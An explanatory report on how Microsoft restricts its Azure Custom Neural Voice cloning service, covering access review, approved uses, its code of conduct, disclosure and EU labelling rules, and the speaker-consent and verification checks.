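# How Microsoft restricts voice cloning in Azure: Custom Neural Voice and its access controls

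## What Custom Neural Voice does and why Microsoft restricted it

Custom Neural Voice is a service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, that builds a synthetic copy of a person's voice from recordings of that person speaking. The copy, called a voice model, is software that reads aloud any text a customer supplies in that voice. Companies use these models for telephone and chat assistants, audiobooks, language lessons and cartoon characters. Microsoft's more recent documentation calls the service "custom voice" or "professional voice".

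Azure customers can use a large stock of ready-made voices without special permission, but to copy a voice, a company has to apply, say what it wants the voice for and wait for Microsoft's approval. It also needs the consent of the person whose voice the model copies (the "voice talent") and must tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. Microsoft developed these conditions through internal reviews of the harm the technology could do, and later used them as a template for restricting facial recognition.

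### From recordings to a voice model

Custom Neural Voice uses three components to turn text into speech, as Liao (2021) explained in *Build a natural custom voice for your brand* when Microsoft launched the service. A text analyzer converts the text into a sequence of phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" and "p" in "bat" and "pat". A neural network called the acoustic model then predicts how the particular speaker would say those phonemes, including the timbre, speed, intonation and stress. A second network, the vocoder, converts the acoustic model's description of the sound into audio. The two networks have about 50 layers in total, according to *Are you talking to me?*, a Microsoft feature article from the launch.

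To make a new voice, a customer uploads recordings and the scripts that the speaker read. Microsoft already has a base model, trained on many people's speech, that captures how sounds generally combine. Training on the customer's recordings adapts this model to one speaker, which is why customers need relatively little audio. Liao said that older methods needed 10,000 lines or more to produce a fluent voice, and that the new one took about a tenth of the effort. *How to Create a Custom Neural Voice* (Adeogba, 2021) gave a range of 300 to 2,000 sentences (roughly 30 minutes to three hours of speech) and recommended the upper end for production voices. Microsoft's current documentation still gives 300 as the minimum.

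The telecoms company AT&T used the service to give Bugs Bunny a voice in its Dallas store, where a life-size animated Bugs greets visitors by name and enlists them in a hunt for golden carrots. An approved Bugs voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines in a studio, which would take about 20 hours at the 100 lines an hour that Adeogba suggests for planning. A team from Warner Bros. then worked with Microsoft through successive versions of the voice until it had the character's inflections. No actor could record every visitor's name and every reply in a live conversation in advance, but the model can produce sentences that the actor never read.

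### The impersonation concern

That same ability makes the technology easy to abuse. After the actor reads 2,000 lines, the model can speak any line, including ones the actor would have refused. Half an hour of speech is also not much, and many politicians, executives and podcasters have far more than that online. Microsoft recommends studio recordings, and the quality of the voice depends heavily on them, but Adeogba also mentions an option for customers whose recordings have no transcripts. The amount of audio required would not, by itself, stop a stranger from copying a public figure, so other safeguards are needed.

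Microsoft described its concern in fairly general terms. Liao wrote that the company had limited access partly to counter "harmful deepfakes", meaning synthetic media that passes for a recording of a real person. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in a June 2022 post on the Microsoft blog that it was easy to imagine someone using the service to impersonate speakers and deceive listeners. In advice to customers on its Tech Community site, Microsoft gave a more concrete scenario in which a trial project clones a prominent person's voice and someone then uses the clone to make false statements. Liao and Crampton based their concern on what the technology could do and cited no particular fraud.

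By 2026 Microsoft was describing the problem as a present one. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that generative systems have made it easier to fake voices, messages and images convincingly, and that malicious actors have used AI to scale up fraud and impersonation. As an example, it cites a 2025 case in which Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and international law enforcement dismantled a technical-support fraud network that used AI to target older adults. The report's short account of the case does not mention cloned voices, so it is better evidence of AI-assisted fraud in general than of voice fraud.

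Microsoft still had reasons to keep the product. The Beijing Hongdandan Visually Impaired Service Center makes audiobooks in the voice of Lina, a trainer its blind listeners already know. People who expect to lose their speech through illness can "bank" their voice and keep using a synthetic version of it. A ban would have ended these uses along with the impersonations, so Microsoft had to decide who should get access and on what terms.

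### The Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft has an internal procedure for questions of this kind, called the Sensitive Uses review. It began in 2018 under the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts who advise the company on AI. Since 2019 it has belonged to the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI policies. Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* gives the fullest public description of the review.

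A review starts when Microsoft staff are developing or deploying an AI system and its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- risk significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (Microsoft, 2022) has product teams list every use they can think of, however outlandish, and sort the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. If any of them matches a trigger, the team must report the system. Misuses matter most for a voice service, because a talking rabbit in a phone shop would probably not match a trigger, but a forged statement in a real person's voice might. The public version of the *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022), the company's rulebook for teams that build AI, made this duty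 explicit and added a new check at least once a year.

After a team reports a system, the Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI takes the case. Its members have backgrounds in law, engineering, policy and the social sciences. They review the product documents with the project team and its Responsible AI Champion, a colleague whose job includes spotting such problems, and consult specialists elsewhere in the company. Unusually novel or high-impact cases go to a Sensitive Uses Panel for advice. The panel draws on Microsoft staff from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing roles. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a somewhat different process, in which hard cases go from a working group of the Aether Committee to the committee itself and then to the senior leadership team, which decides.

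The reviewers can add requirements to a project beyond those that apply to everyone under the Standard, or conclude that Microsoft should not do the work. The training page gives an example in which they did both. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group judged the traffic stop use premature, and the agency dropped it. For the prison uses, the group allowed a proof of concept, with human control over the system and training for the staff. The decisions differed because of the use, since the customer and the technology were the same throughout. Microsoft takes much the same approach to synthetic voices.

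*The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021) reports more than 200 reviews under this procedure since July 2019. The figure was over 600 by May 2023, and the 2026 report gives more than 1,900 submissions, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. The 2021 post says Microsoft had turned down some projects, but not how many.

### What is public about the voice reviews

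There is little on record about how Microsoft reviewed Custom Neural Voice itself. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft says that the service went through "several" Sensitive Uses reviews as it developed and became more widely available, and it lists the resulting controls. It does not date the reviews, name the people who took part, or say which trigger applied, what evidence the reviewers considered or which options they rejected. Crampton's post does not include these details either. At the launch, Eric Boyd, then the corporate vice president for Azure's AI platform, said that Microsoft had run "a number of studies" and had talked to the voice-acting industry and to ethicists, but the feature article that quotes him does not identify the studies.

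An outsider can therefore read the rules but can't reconstruct the argument for them. For instance, the published material doesn't settle whether the reviewers thought consent checks alone would be too weak, or whether they considered opening the service to everyone with a watermark on the output.

What it does contain is the outcome. Crampton called it a "layered control framework", and the 2022 post on the Microsoft blog describes these layers:

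- Access: Microsoft restricts which customers may use the service.
- Uses: it defines acceptable uses in advance, in a Transparency Note (a document on what a system can do, where it falls short and what it is for) and a code of conduct.
- Speaker: technical guardrails help ensure that the person takes an active part in the making of the synthetic voice.

The 2023 paper breaks the same framework into smaller pieces, listing the application form, the speaker's consent and the service's terms of use separately. The case for layers is that each catches something the others would miss. Approving a customer doesn't prove whose voice is on the recordings, and a consent recording doesn't limit what the customer later makes the voice say, which the code of conduct covers. The layers also differ in how they are enforced. Speaker verification, which compares the consent recording with the training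 audio, can block a training run automatically, while a code of conduct works only if customers obey it or Microsoft discovers violations.

Microsoft says the Sensitive Uses process also led to its Limited Access policy, under which customers must apply to use certain sensitive Azure services and may use them only for approved purposes.

### The sequence from 2019 to 2022

Judging by the dates, Microsoft already restricted voice copying before June 2022, though some press coverage gives the impression that it sold the technology freely until then.

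Liao dates the first preview of Custom Neural Voice to September 2019, and Microsoft's Azure notice of 4 November 2019, *Azure Cognitive Services capabilities are now in preview*, includes it. InfoQ's report on the 2021 launch, *Microsoft Announces Limited Access to Its Neural Text-to-Speech AI*, put the preview in September of "last year" (2020), but the Azure notice predates that. Microsoft also issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019. It is less clear how Microsoft chose its customers during the preview.

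General availability followed on 4 February 2021. The service was now ready for production use and ran in more Azure regions, but it was not open to everyone. Liao's announcement linked to an application form, and VentureBeat reported at the time that customers had to apply and get Microsoft's approval. In December 2021, Adeogba's instructions still began with the application, before casting an actor or writing a script.

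Microsoft did not publish the second version of the Standard until June 2022, alongside Crampton's post. Klie (2022), in *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities*, presented the limits on customers and uses as part of a new plan to scale the technology back, and dated the first Standard to 2001. *Microsoft Restricts Custom Voice and Facial Recognition AI Access*, from the trade site Voicebot, is more accurate, noting that Microsoft had held approval rights "from the beginning". But it also opens by saying that the company had begun narrowing access, and it credits the new Standard with adding controls on the voice service without identifying one that was new that month.

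Crampton discussed voice and facial recognition under a single heading, so it is easy to confuse when their restrictions were introduced. Crampton wrote that Microsoft had already "restricted" access to Custom Neural Voice and "will apply" similar controls to facial recognition. The post does not mention whether Microsoft also tightened the voice rules in June 2022.

Microsoft announced new limits on facial recognition. It said it would offer those services only to partners and managed customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team. It would also restrict the services to a defined list of uses and build technical controls into them. Existing customers got a transition period. Microsoft had largely avoided the need for one with Custom Neural Voice because access was already restricted when the service became generally available.

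In the same post, Crampton announced that Microsoft was retiring, rather than restricting, the Azure Face features meant to infer emotional states and attributes such as gender and age. Part of the objection to inferring emotions was scientific, because experts disagree about what an emotion is and how well anyone can read one from a face across different regions and groups of people. Vetting customers doesn't fix a tool whose readings may be wrong no matter who uses it. It can keep a tool that works away from people who would abuse it, and the problem with Custom Neural Voice was that it worked well enough to fool people.

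## Applying for access, permitted uses and disclosure to listeners

### How registration works

Microsoft accepts only managed customers for Custom Neural Voice, so a company's relationship with Microsoft matters before its plans do. The registration guidance that Microsoft was publishing in April 2026 sets out these steps:

1. The customer submits a form for the service from a company email address. Microsoft automatically rejects personal addresses.
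2. On the form, the customer chooses a use case from a fixed list. A customer whose idea isn't on the list can suggest it through a feedback form, but can't get access for it in the meantime.
3. Microsoft replies by email within 5 to 10 business days, although some reviews take longer.
4. An approved customer can start work straight away in its Azure subscription, but only for the use it chose. A rejected customer may address the reasons and apply again.

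Companies without an account team may also submit the form, and Microsoft will check whether they are eligible. But according to the guidance, Microsoft can't currently accept requests to become a managed customer, so these companies have few options. Managed customers have no right to approval either, since Microsoft grants access at its "sole discretion", according to *Migrate from custom voice to custom neural voice*, its guide for users of an older product.

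In *Custom Avatar*, Amrutha M (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum why an application for a synthetic presenter had gone unanswered. A Microsoft moderator estimated that approval and setup would take one to two weeks, or longer in some cases. A second moderator suggested asking the sales team about becoming a managed customer, which doesn't fit well with the written guidance. That moderator also said managed customers could ask their Microsoft contact to speed up a request.

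Under the Azure contract terms in place in September 2026, an approved customer may use the service only for the purposes on its registration form and must keep any commitments it made there. Microsoft can ask the customer to confirm that its details and stated use are still accurate, and the customer has 10 business days to respond. If Microsoft needs more information, the customer has 30 business days to provide it.

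Microsoft also made existing customers register again. According to an older version of Microsoft's guidance, anyone using Custom Neural Voice on 21 June 2022 had until 30 June 2023 to submit a new form, select a use case and get approval. This applied even to customers Microsoft had already vetted, and those without a new approval lost access after the deadline. Voice customers therefore had a transition period too, and Klie was partly right to report that Microsoft tightened access in June 2022.

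Microsoft still restricted access to custom voice in late 2026. The September contract lists it as a Limited Access service. In August, Microsoft let companies connect custom voices to its call-centre software, but *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) says they must first get Limited Access approval. Customers use the same review to request voice cloning with a newer model, according to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*.

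### The lite version

Microsoft offers one way to try the technology without applying for access. *Custom voice lite*, still available in April 2026, lets anyone with an Azure subscription make a moderate-quality copy of their voice in Speech Studio, Microsoft's web tool for speech projects. The user records 20 to 50 sentences that Microsoft supplies, and training takes less than an hour of computing time. The user can then listen to 20 samples of the new voice reading a different set of Microsoft's sentences.

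Microsoft chooses both the text used to train a trial voice and the text the voice speaks, so a trial user can't upload a politician's speeches or type in a forged statement. To use the voice for anything else, the customer must apply for full access and submit a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that their voice is being copied. A project without that recording expires after 90 days.

In the professional version, customers may upload their own recordings before Microsoft grants approval, but they can't train a voice on them until it does.

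### The approved uses

A Transparency Note that Microsoft had online in July 2025 lists nine approved uses for Custom Neural Voice and prohibits all others. They fall into three groups:

- **Fictional brand or character voices only:** education, entertainment, marketing, public announcements, and virtual assistants or chatbots.
- **The speaker's own writing:** a voice may read content that the voice talent wrote.
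- **Real or fictional voices:** accessibility (such as audio description, or speech for people with speech impairments), telephone systems, and translation.

Five of the nine uses are therefore limited to fictional voices. A human actor still supplies the recordings, as with Bugs Bunny, but the audience hears a character. On a plain reading, a company can't clone a film star's voice to read its advertisements as the star, even if the star agrees, though it could hire the star to voice a cartoon mascot. An author can have a synthetic voice read their own book because that falls under self-authored content. The audiobooks in the voice of Lina, the trainer in Beijing, presumably qualify as an accessibility feature.

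The public announcements category covers venues, traffic, weather, events and schedules. Microsoft says the category isn't intended for journalistic or news content. A synthetic voice could announce that a bridge has closed, but a news report on the council's neglect of the bridge would fall outside the category.

These limits apply to copying a particular voice. Customers may use Microsoft's ready-made voices for the same nine purposes and for others without registering, as long as they follow the general terms. For example, a publisher can have a ready-made voice read the news without asking Microsoft first.

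### What the code of conduct forbids

Customers with an approved use can still break the rules by making the voice say prohibited things. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general contract for its cloud products, requires customers to follow its AI code of conduct. The code bans, among other things, deception, impersonation without consent, hate speech, sexually explicit material and content that exploits children.

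The code also forbids simulating the voice or image of politicians or government officials, even with their consent. Microsoft doesn't explain this rule in the code, but a likely reason is that the speaker's consent doesn't protect listeners, who are mostly the ones harmed by a false official statement. Forgeries would also be harder to spot if the public got used to hearing authorised synthetic versions of ministers' voices.

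Until 2025, speech customers had their own code, the *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*. Microsoft merged it with the codes for facial recognition and generative AI on 26 February 2025, and on 1 April issued version 2.0, a single code for all its AI services. The table compares the 2024 speech code with version 2.0.

| Subject | 2024 speech code | Unified code, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
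| Politicians and officials | No simulation, even with consent | Same ban, now across Microsoft's AI services |
| Impersonating anyone else | Requires "explicit permission" | Requires "explicit and valid consent" |
| Disclosure | Users should not mistake the voice for a real person | Also covers false impressions that content is authentic or that a particular person said it |
| Unsolicited calls and bulk messages | Banned outright | Mentioned only as a means of deceiving or manipulating people |
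| Lending authority to financial, health, legal, political or spiritual content | Banned | No equivalent |
| Disguising political positions or spreading unattributed content | Banned | No direct equivalent |
| Consequence of a violation | Customers "will lose access" | Customers "may lose access", at Microsoft's discretion |

The unified code dropped the ban on using a voice to lend authority to statements, whether true or false, which is probably the most important change for synthetic voices. A bank that used a fatherly voice to make accurate investment advice more persuasive might have broken the 2024 code. The unified code still prohibits deceptive content about health, safety, elections and civic life, but that doesn't cover accurate advice in a persuasive voice. It also narrowed the ban on unsolicited calls, although the general contract separately prohibits spam.

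Microsoft explains the merger only briefly. In the document history, it says that the first version consolidated the three codes and "removed redundancies", and in the introduction it adds that the new structure fits better with emerging laws such as the EU AI Act. Redundancy is a weak explanation for dropping the authority ban, because nothing else in the new code replaces it.

Parts of the new code are stricter. Customers must take technical measures against fraudulent accounts and misuse, test their applications continuously, and keep appropriate human oversight. They must not build a chatbot with the persona of a specific person without that person's explicit consent, or try to find and remove the hidden marks that identify AI content. The merged code still requires customers to give users a way to report problems.

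Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) shows that the contract around the code has also changed. In May 2026, the company added terms on automated detection of violations. In June, it made clear that the code also covers other companies' models on its Foundry platform, and in July, August and November it made small clarifications to the responsible-use terms. The log lists no replacement for version 2.0, but Microsoft can update the code separately from the contract. In the 2024 code, it promised to email recent speech users about changes. The unified code has no such promise and leaves customers responsible for following the latest version.

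### Telling listeners that the voice is synthetic

The code requires customers to disclose that a voice is synthetic, so that listeners are unlikely to think they are hearing a real person. This applies even when the person whose voice was copied agreed to it. At the launch in 2021, Microsoft gave the example of a book read in a synthetic copy of its author's voice, where listeners might otherwise assume the author had recorded it in a studio.

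The code sets a result for customers to achieve but leaves the wording and timing of disclosure to them. Microsoft's *Disclosure design patterns for synthetic voices* offers advice on both. It distinguishes between explicit disclosure, which states outright where the voice came from, and implicit cues such as a distinctive sound, a pattern of lights or an obviously artificial avatar.

Customers first assess how much disclosure their product needs. If the need is "high", Microsoft recommends at least one explicit method of disclosure, along with implicit cues from the start. If it is "low", Microsoft says disclosure may be minimal or unnecessary. This is hard to reconcile with a code that requires disclosure from everyone. A customer who followed the design advice and misled listeners would still be in breach, because only the code is binding.

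The best way to tell listeners explicitly that a voice is synthetic depends on how they encounter it. On a phone line or a speaker without a screen, Microsoft recommends a spoken introduction, in which the voice actor can explain in the first person where the synthetic voice came from. Audio players can show a byline, as in Microsoft's news example. If a product is for young children, the developer should inform the parents, perhaps with a simple question to check that an adult has read the notice. Any visual notice needs an audio equivalent or alternative text for blind users.

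Microsoft considers the first encounter the best time to disclose that a voice is synthetic, but it also suggests later reminders. For instance, if a caller asks a synthetic assistant a personal question, the assistant can mention that it is artificial or offer to transfer the caller to a human.

### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes much of this a legal requirement. It began to apply on 2 August 2026 and splits the duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, summarises two of the duties. People must know when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious. Synthetic audio, video, images and text must carry machine-readable marks so that others can detect them.

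Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, according to the law firm COBALT. The Act defines deepfakes to include audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely seem authentic. A cloned voice can easily meet that definition, even when the person has agreed to the cloning.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) stresses that the amendment postponed only certain duties. The December deadline has passed, so the marking duty now also applies to older systems, which would include Custom Neural Voice. Content already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need marks, though the European Commission recommends adding them where technically feasible.

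The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. A code of practice on marking was published on 10 June, and COBALT describes it as voluntary but useful for showing compliance. Someone listening on the phone can't detect a machine-readable mark, so a company that relies on its supplier's marks still has to tell its callers that the voice is synthetic.

### Three applications

The following cases are invented, and Microsoft would have the final say on each.

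An insurer wants its otter mascot to answer the phone and help customers with claims. Microsoft approves telephone systems as a use and allows fictional voices, so the insurer has a good case for access if it is a managed customer and has the voice actor's consent. The otter should introduce itself as a digital assistant at the start of each call, which would meet Microsoft's disclosure rule and help with the EU's.

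If the otter rejected claims by itself, the insurer could break the code's ban on consequential financial decisions without appropriate human oversight. Under the 2024 code, a trusted mascot recommending a policy might also have counted as lending credibility to financial content, but that objection no longer applies. If the insurer wanted the otter to call strangers, it would still need to stay within the use on its form.

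A news site might want to offer audio versions of its articles in the voice of its best-known reporter. The reporter's own articles appear to qualify as self-authored content, and the exclusion of news applies to a different category. Articles by colleagues don't qualify, because the reporter didn't write them. Offering those to the whole audience would stretch the accessibility category, though the site might argue that the audio is narration for blind readers.

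It would be simpler to use the cloned voice for the reporter's work and a ready-made voice for everything else. The site could explain in a byline beside the audio player that the reporter wrote the article and that a synthetic version of their voice is reading it. In the EU, the deepfake rule would probably require such a notice anyway.

A city could not use a synthetic copy of its mayor's voice to announce tram stops and delays. Microsoft's code of conduct forbids simulating an official's voice even with consent, and the approved use for public announcements requires a fictional brand or character voice. Hiring an impressionist to make the recordings wouldn't help, since the result would still simulate the mayor.

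Microsoft's code of conduct bans synthetic versions of politicians' voices, so a city could not clone its mayor's voice for tram announcements. It could use a ready-made voice or hire an actor to voice a fictional conductor. The mayor could also record the announcements in person, since the rules concern synthetic speech. The ban looks harsher if the mayor is losing the ability to speak. Helping people with speech impairments is an approved use, but the code has no medical exception for politicians. Read literally, it would stop a serving mayor from using a synthetic voice made from their own earlier recordings, which any other resident could have.

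### How Microsoft finds and punishes violations

Microsoft can learn about misuse from the public, customers or its own checks. It has an online portal for abuse reports, and in the code it asks customers who report a problem to include technical details from the service where they can. The general contract allows Microsoft to run automated classifiers, which are programs that flag likely violations, but doesn't specify how they would work for speech.

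The contract also allows Microsoft to keep a copy of every synthetic voice customers create and to use it when investigating an alleged violation. An investigator with a suspicious recording could have the stored voice read the same words and compare the two. But Microsoft is not obliged to do this, and someone would first have to suspect that the recording came from Azure. Classifiers are also limited, because a harmless-looking sentence gives little indication of where the customer will play it or whether listeners will know it is synthetic.

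If a customer breaks the Limited Access terms, for instance by using a voice for a purpose it didn't list on its form, Microsoft may limit, suspend or end its access without warning, to the extent reasonably necessary. A customer that stops meeting the eligibility criteria normally gets 12 months' notice, unless security, legal or performance concerns require faster action.

Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how many companies apply for Custom Neural Voice, how many it approves, refuses or later cuts off, or how often people misuse the voices. Its count of Sensitive Uses submissions covers all kinds of AI, so it can't be used in place of these figures.

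## Obtaining and checking the speaker's consent

Microsoft can approve a customer without knowing whose voice the customer will copy, so it has a separate procedure for the speaker's consent. When a company hires an actor, the actor gives the written part of that consent to the company. Microsoft receives only a short recording, which it can check automatically.

### The written permission

Microsoft requires a customer to get explicit written permission from the voice talent before making a synthetic voice. The agreement must also cover how long the customer may use the voice, for what purposes, and any limits on what the voice may say. For example, an actor who voices an insurer's cartoon mascot might agree to three years of use in phone calls, on condition that the voice is never used to discuss politics.

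Microsoft's *Text to speech FAQ* makes no recommendations on contracts with voice actors and leaves the customer and the actor to negotiate the terms. Microsoft also doesn't need a copy of the actor's written permission. A contract that allowed any lawful use forever would address both duration and use, and Microsoft would not normally see it.

The customer must also give the actor, or the actor's representative, a Microsoft document called *Disclosure for voice and avatar talent*. It explains how developers make synthetic voices and how the voices work. Microsoft requires this because some actors may not know how people could misuse the technology. The upload procedure doesn't require proof that the actor received the document or understood it.

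The document also covers the customer's legal duties for biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or voice that can identify a person. According to a passage quoted in Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against Microsoft, customers who process such data with Microsoft's products are responsible for notifying the people concerned, getting their consent and deleting the data, as the applicable law requires.

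### The recorded statement

Next, the actor reads a set statement aloud. In the English version, the actor gives their first and last name and says they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used" by a named company to create and use a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft supplies the text in several languages, and the actor must read it in the language of the training recordings.

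In the English text of Microsoft's consent statement, the speaker acknowledges that a particular company plans to copy their voice, but doesn't say "I agree". The text doesn't mention how long or for what purposes the company may use the voice, or what the speaker will be paid. The recording is good evidence that the speaker knew about the plan, but much weaker evidence of what they agreed to.

Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* gives the steps for uploading the statement in Speech Studio:

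1. The customer describes the voice and its intended scenarios, which must be consistent with the application for access.
2. The customer uploads the statement. The actor should have recorded it with the same settings, environment and speaking style as the training recordings.
3. The customer enters the actor's name and the company's name. Both must match the recording and be in the same language.
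4. Once the actor's status changes to "Succeeded", the customer can go on to train the voice.

Microsoft may transcribe the statement automatically to check that the actor kept to the script. It then creates a profile for the actor, and the customer must link the training recordings to that profile. In the newer Foundry portal, customers add those recordings only after the status changes to "Succeeded", so any check that the voice in the recordings matches the one in the statement has to come later.

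At the launch in 2021, Microsoft said the voices had to match before a customer could begin training. In its more recent data documentation, Microsoft says only that it "may" compare the voices and "may" require verification before a customer trains or retrains a model. This wording could just be a legal precaution to reserve the right to process biometric data, but outsiders can't tell from it whether Microsoft checks every new voice.

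If the voices don't match, training should not start. Microsoft doesn't explain in its instructions what error the customer sees, whether staff review the result, or how to challenge it. An honest customer's best option is probably to record the statement again under the same conditions as the training data.

### How speaker verification works

The software first converts each recording into a voice signature, which Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Speaker Recognition* defines as a list of numbers representing the characteristics of a person's voice. For Custom Neural Voice, it makes one signature from the consent statement and the other from randomly chosen audio in the training recordings.

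The software then compares the two lists. Microsoft documented this step most fully for Speaker Recognition, a separate service that let customers verify speakers in their own products. That service scored each match from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the recordings were more likely to come from the same person. It accepted any pair whose score reached a chosen threshold.

Speaker verification can wrongly accept recordings of two different people (a false match) or wrongly reject two recordings of the same person (a false rejection). Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, because a person's voice varies from day to day and some people sound alike.

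In this invented example, ten customers each submit a statement and a set of training recordings. In six cases the same person made both, and the scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.45. In the other four, different people made them, and the scores are 0.61, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.10.

| Invented threshold | False matches (out of 4) | False rejections (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
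| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the software accepts the wrong voice that scored 0.61 and rejects the genuine speaker who scored 0.45. At 0.70, it rejects the wrong voice but also the genuine speaker who scored 0.66.

The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* suggests that a bank would want a high threshold, while a smart device that personalises content could use a lower one. Voice cloning is closer to the bank's case, because a false match could let a customer clone the voice of someone who never agreed, while a false rejection may only require another recording session.

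If mismatches are rare, a strict threshold can reject more genuine customers than mismatched ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers submit recordings and only 10 of them have the wrong speaker. If the software catches 9 of those 10 but wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine pairs, it will reject about 29 customers, about 20 of whom submitted genuine pairs. Someone needs to review these cases, and Microsoft recommended human review to customers who used Speaker Recognition.

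Microsoft doesn't appear to publish the threshold or the error rates for its consent check. It says only that the signatures must match with "reasonable confidence". Its public Speaker Recognition service, since retired, had a default threshold of 0.5, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the consent check uses the same figure. A volunteer moderator answering Karyna (2025) on a Microsoft forum gave the retirement date as 30 September 2025.

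The old documentation suggests where the consent check might be less reliable. Speaker Recognition worked better with more speech, and the consent statement is a single sentence. Microsoft had tuned and evaluated the service for speech with no set wording in eight languages, and hadn't tested it on people under 18 or people with speech disorders.

### What a match proves

A match is evidence that the same voice is on both recordings, but it doesn't establish the speaker's legal identity. The speaker says a name and the customer types it in, but the upload steps don't include checking an identity document. Microsoft also warned that Speaker Recognition was not intended to tell a live person from a recording or an imitation.

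A match also doesn't show that the speaker understood the agreement or was free to refuse it. A company might ask its receptionist to record the statement a week before deciding whether to renew her contract. Her recordings could score as well as those of an actor with an agent and a lawyer, even if she felt unable to refuse, got no extra pay and didn't realise that the company could go on using her voice after she left.

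The check is still useful against a customer who has many recordings of a person but not their cooperation, which was Microsoft's initial concern. Merely asking such a customer to tick a box confirming consent would do little to stop them.

In March 2025, the American non-profit organisation Consumer Reports assessed voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The organisation found that several of these companies relied on little more than a ticked box to confirm the speaker's consent. The assessment did not include Microsoft.

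The investigators used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript, which asked for a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI had somewhat better safeguards, but Consumer Reports found weaknesses in both.

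Consumer Reports called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and its recommendations included unique audio consent statements (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Microsoft's procedure partly meets this recommendation, since speakers name themselves and the company, but the rest of the wording is the same for everyone. In principle, this is stricter than a ticked box. But Descript's product also used a recorded statement, and a practical test showed that it gave little protection. The 2025 assessment doesn't show how Microsoft's check would have performed.

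### Pay, control and the actors' objections

Microsoft recommends, but doesn't require, that voice talent have control over how and where their voice model is used and "be compensated for its use". It also recommends that customers give well-known speakers a way to edit or approve what the synthetic voice will say. The consent procedure doesn't check whether customers follow this advice.

Some of Microsoft's advice favours the customer. *Recording voice samples for custom neural voice* tells customers that they will usually want to own the recordings they make. An actor who gives up the recordings can keep some control over the model only if the contract limits how the customer may use those recordings. Otherwise, the customer may be able to train another voice from the same sessions.

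Voice actors object mainly to losing control of their voices. In MarketScale's *NAVA calls for safeguards for voice actors*, the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US group, argues that actors who can't control what their voice says lose value as a brand and may no longer be able to earn a living by licensing it. NAVA also sees this loss of control as a threat to actors' freedom of speech. It offers free contract language that limits a client's use of sound files to the job the actor did. With that clause, an actor who recorded a training video could object if the client later used the audio to build a synthetic voice.

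Companies that make synthetic voices say consent is already central to their work. In a promotional article that Microsoft published in January 2023, the voice company Veritone called both written and verbal consent crucial and said it controlled access to its voice models. Ashley Bailey, a product marketing director at Veritone, argued that the technology spares actors repetitive work, such as naming every city "over and over again".

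An actor who is paid each time the synthetic voice reads the list may welcome this, but one on a one-off fee could lose the work. Microsoft leaves the contract terms to negotiation, so actors who can afford to turn a job down get the most protection.

### Speakers with speech disorders

The contract is especially important for a patient who needs a synthetic voice to talk to their family. An actor may want the right to stop a company from using their voice, but a patient is more likely to worry that the company will take the voice away. Microsoft advises customers to consider specifying how long the person may use the voice, who will own or license it, how to delete it, and how to prevent unauthorised access.

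Microsoft also recommends adapting the recording sessions, because people who slur or can't pronounce certain words may need breaks or extra sessions. They may also want to change the voice later because they have aged or would prefer a different pitch or accent.

The consent check is poorly suited to people who bank their voice because they are losing their speech. Microsoft wants the consent statement and the training recordings to have the same speaking style, but a person whose speech is deteriorating may sound different a few weeks later. If the check has the same limits as the old public service, it could be more likely to reject such a person wrongly. Someone who loses their speech before recording the statement can't complete the standard procedure, which requires them to read it aloud. People who plan to bank their voice would be wise to record the statement early.

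### What happens to the voice data

Microsoft treats the pieces of data differently:

- **Voice signatures:** Microsoft keeps these only for as long as it needs to verify the speaker, which it may do more than once. It may also use them to investigate misuse.
- **The consent statement and the actor's profile:** Microsoft keeps these for as long as it considers necessary for the security and integrity of the service.
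- **Training recordings:** the customer can delete these, or keep them in its own storage from the start.
- **The voice model:** the customer has the exclusive right to use it.

An actor who wants their voice withdrawn has to rely mainly on their contract with Microsoft's customer. Even if the customer deletes everything it can, Microsoft may still have the consent statement and a copy of the model.

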